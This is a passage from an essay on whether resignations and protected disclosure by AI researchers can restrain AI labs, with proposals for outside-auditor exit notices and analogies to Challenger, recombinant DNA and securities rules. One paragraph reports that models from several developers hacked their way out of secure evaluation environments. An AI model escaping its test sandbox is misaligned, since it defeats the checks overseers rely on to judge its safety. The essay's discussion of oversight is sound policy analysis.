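AI researchers need no licence, unlike auditors and lawyers, who can lose theirs for breaking their profession's rules. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computer scientists, has a code of ethics, but researchers do not have to join, and the society cannot bar anyone from working. Many engineers in American industry have no licence either, so in this respect AI labs are closer to Boeing than to an accounting firm.

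A professional duty makes a resignation harder for an employer to absorb, because the replacement has the same duty. Outsiders can also judge the resignation against a published rule. No law requires an individual researcher to certify a model before its release, so a lab has no equivalent of Ruth's signature on a valve certificate.

Legislators could create an auditor-style notice without licensing the whole field. They could require each lab to have an outside safety auditor, with rules like these:

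- The lab may not train or release its most capable models while the post is empty.
- It must announce the auditor's departure within four business days, whether the auditor resigned or the lab ended the contract. Otherwise a lab could dismiss an auditor who was about to quit.
- It must disclose any serious disagreement from the past two years, and any time the auditor could not get access to a model or no longer trusted what managers said.
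- The auditor publishes a reply, and sends details that would be dangerous to publish only to a regulator.
- Nobody can sue the auditor over an honest reply, and the regulator can demand the underlying records.

The outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December would meet few of these requirements. Under the White House accord, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's safety controls work, and a board committee receives the findings (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

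The companies also have until 31 January 2027, a month after they hire the auditors, to put in place minimum standards for their controls. An auditor who resigned before then might find it hard to show which standard the company had failed to meet. The published commitments set no rule for an auditor's departure, so a company could replace one without telling the public.

The companies could fix part of this themselves by writing an exit notice into the auditor's contract. If the work ended early, the auditor could then publish its reasons and send the evidence to a named government body. A company that agreed to this would take a greater risk by ignoring its auditor, so outsiders would have some reason to take the audit seriously.

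If a director of a company listed on an American stock market resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement on Form 8-K and publish any letter the director sent about it. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company are listed, and Anthropic joined them in November. If a member of Anthropic's board committee quit because managers had ignored the safety auditor, investors should learn of it within days.

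### A cold seal and a forecast

Boisjoly could not quantify the danger to Challenger, but his warning concerned a particular seal at a particular temperature. Anyone could chill the rubber and watch what happened, as Richard Feynman later did with a glass of iced water at a public hearing. Nobody can run a comparable test of the claim that AI may kill everyone within a decade.

Some physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, but they understood the physics well enough to calculate that it was extremely unlikely. AI researchers cannot safely test for a catastrophe either, and AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* notes that they have no agreed way to calculate its probability. Expert estimates ranged from about 1% to near certainty, so a legislator who hears a resigning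 researcher's forecast can easily find another expert who disagrees.

Scientists have sometimes stopped work without being able to measure the danger. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked biologists to suspend certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they did, although they disagreed about the risk. Berg later said they had overestimated it, but that caution made sense because they had no data. After a conference in 1975, the National Institutes of Health made safety guidelines a condition of its funding. AI labs have no common funder that could enforce a pause in this way, and they compete for customers.

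Labs do have better evidence about narrower problems. Samuel Marks of Anthropic pointed out in September that models from several developers had "hacked their way out of secure evaluation environments", as Nolan reported. An employee with the records of such a test is in much the same position as Boisjoly, because another engineer could examine how the model got out and whether managers had known about the weakness.

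SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. If a company's plan promises a test before a model is released and the company skips the test, some employees can report that without having to prove a forecast about the harm the model would have caused.

### What automation does to withdrawn labour

Labs compete for a small number of leading researchers, so one who resigns can expect offers from rivals, which makes her threat to leave credible. But if she joins a rival, outsiders may suspect that she wanted the new job, and the work she objected to may continue at the rival. Losing safety researchers may not slow the building of more powerful models at all.

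AI could weaken even the leading researchers' position. In September Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on its own models' ratings, and people still supervised the work. The figure does not mean that the company could lose 26% of its researchers without slowing down.

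Partial automation can make some people more important. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five for coding and running experiments and five for choosing the experiments and judging the results. If a senior researcher resigns and her less experienced colleagues take ten weeks to do the choosing and judging, the project will take 15 weeks, or 50% longer.

If AI cuts the coding and experiments to one week, the project takes six weeks with her and 11 without her, which is 83% longer. Her resignation then causes a larger proportional delay because a larger share of the project's time depends on her. But if AI learns to choose and judge as well as she does, her resignation causes no delay.

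People whose work AI can already do lose leverage much sooner. In the earlier example, Ruth's company had ten engineers and needed seven to ship valves on time, so four resignations stopped shipments. If AI lets the company manage with three engineers, eight must resign to stop them. If each colleague has a one-in-ten chance of leaving, the chance that Ruth's resignation is decisive falls from about 4.5% to about one in 340,000. A mass walkout by ordinary engineers becomes a much weaker threat, but a joint threat by a few research leaders may remain strong for some time.

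Automation may also reduce the number of people with something to reveal. If AI agents run most of the experiments, fewer employees will see a dangerous result or notice that someone skipped a test. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic hope that more powerful models will also work out how to make their successors safe, so safety research could have fewer human witnesses too.

If Nathan Lambert is right that people will remain a bottleneck, researchers will keep their leverage for longer. Researchers who expect AI to improve itself rapidly should also expect to lose their leverage soon, which gives them a reason to use it now.

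### How far does the analogy hold?

Sayidali and colleagues make the best case for applying the older lessons to AI. They argue that employees see the risks first, and that Congress protected insiders in finance only after Enron and the 2008 crisis. Legislators already know how AI companies can keep people quiet, so they do not need to wait for a similar disaster. The audit rules support this argument because they give a departing auditor a channel for warning investors, which Rotblat and OPM's lawyers lacked. But the argument mainly supports protected disclosure, which an employee can make without resigning.

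The best case against the analogy starts with AI Impacts' point that AI researchers cannot calculate their risk as physicists could. Dario Amodei also argues that a slower Anthropic would leave the technology to worse people. Thiokol could have delayed Challenger without a rival launching that morning instead, but an AI lab that stops training can expect its competitors to carry on.

Amodei has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is still a serious objection to resigning to slow the whole race. It is much weaker when an employee resigns to expose a skipped test or a false safety report. Her company can correct either one without waiting for its rivals, and an outside investigator can check whether she is right. An employee who wants every lab to slow down needs governments to act or the labs to agree among themselves, and her managers cannot deliver either, even if her resignation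 persuades them.
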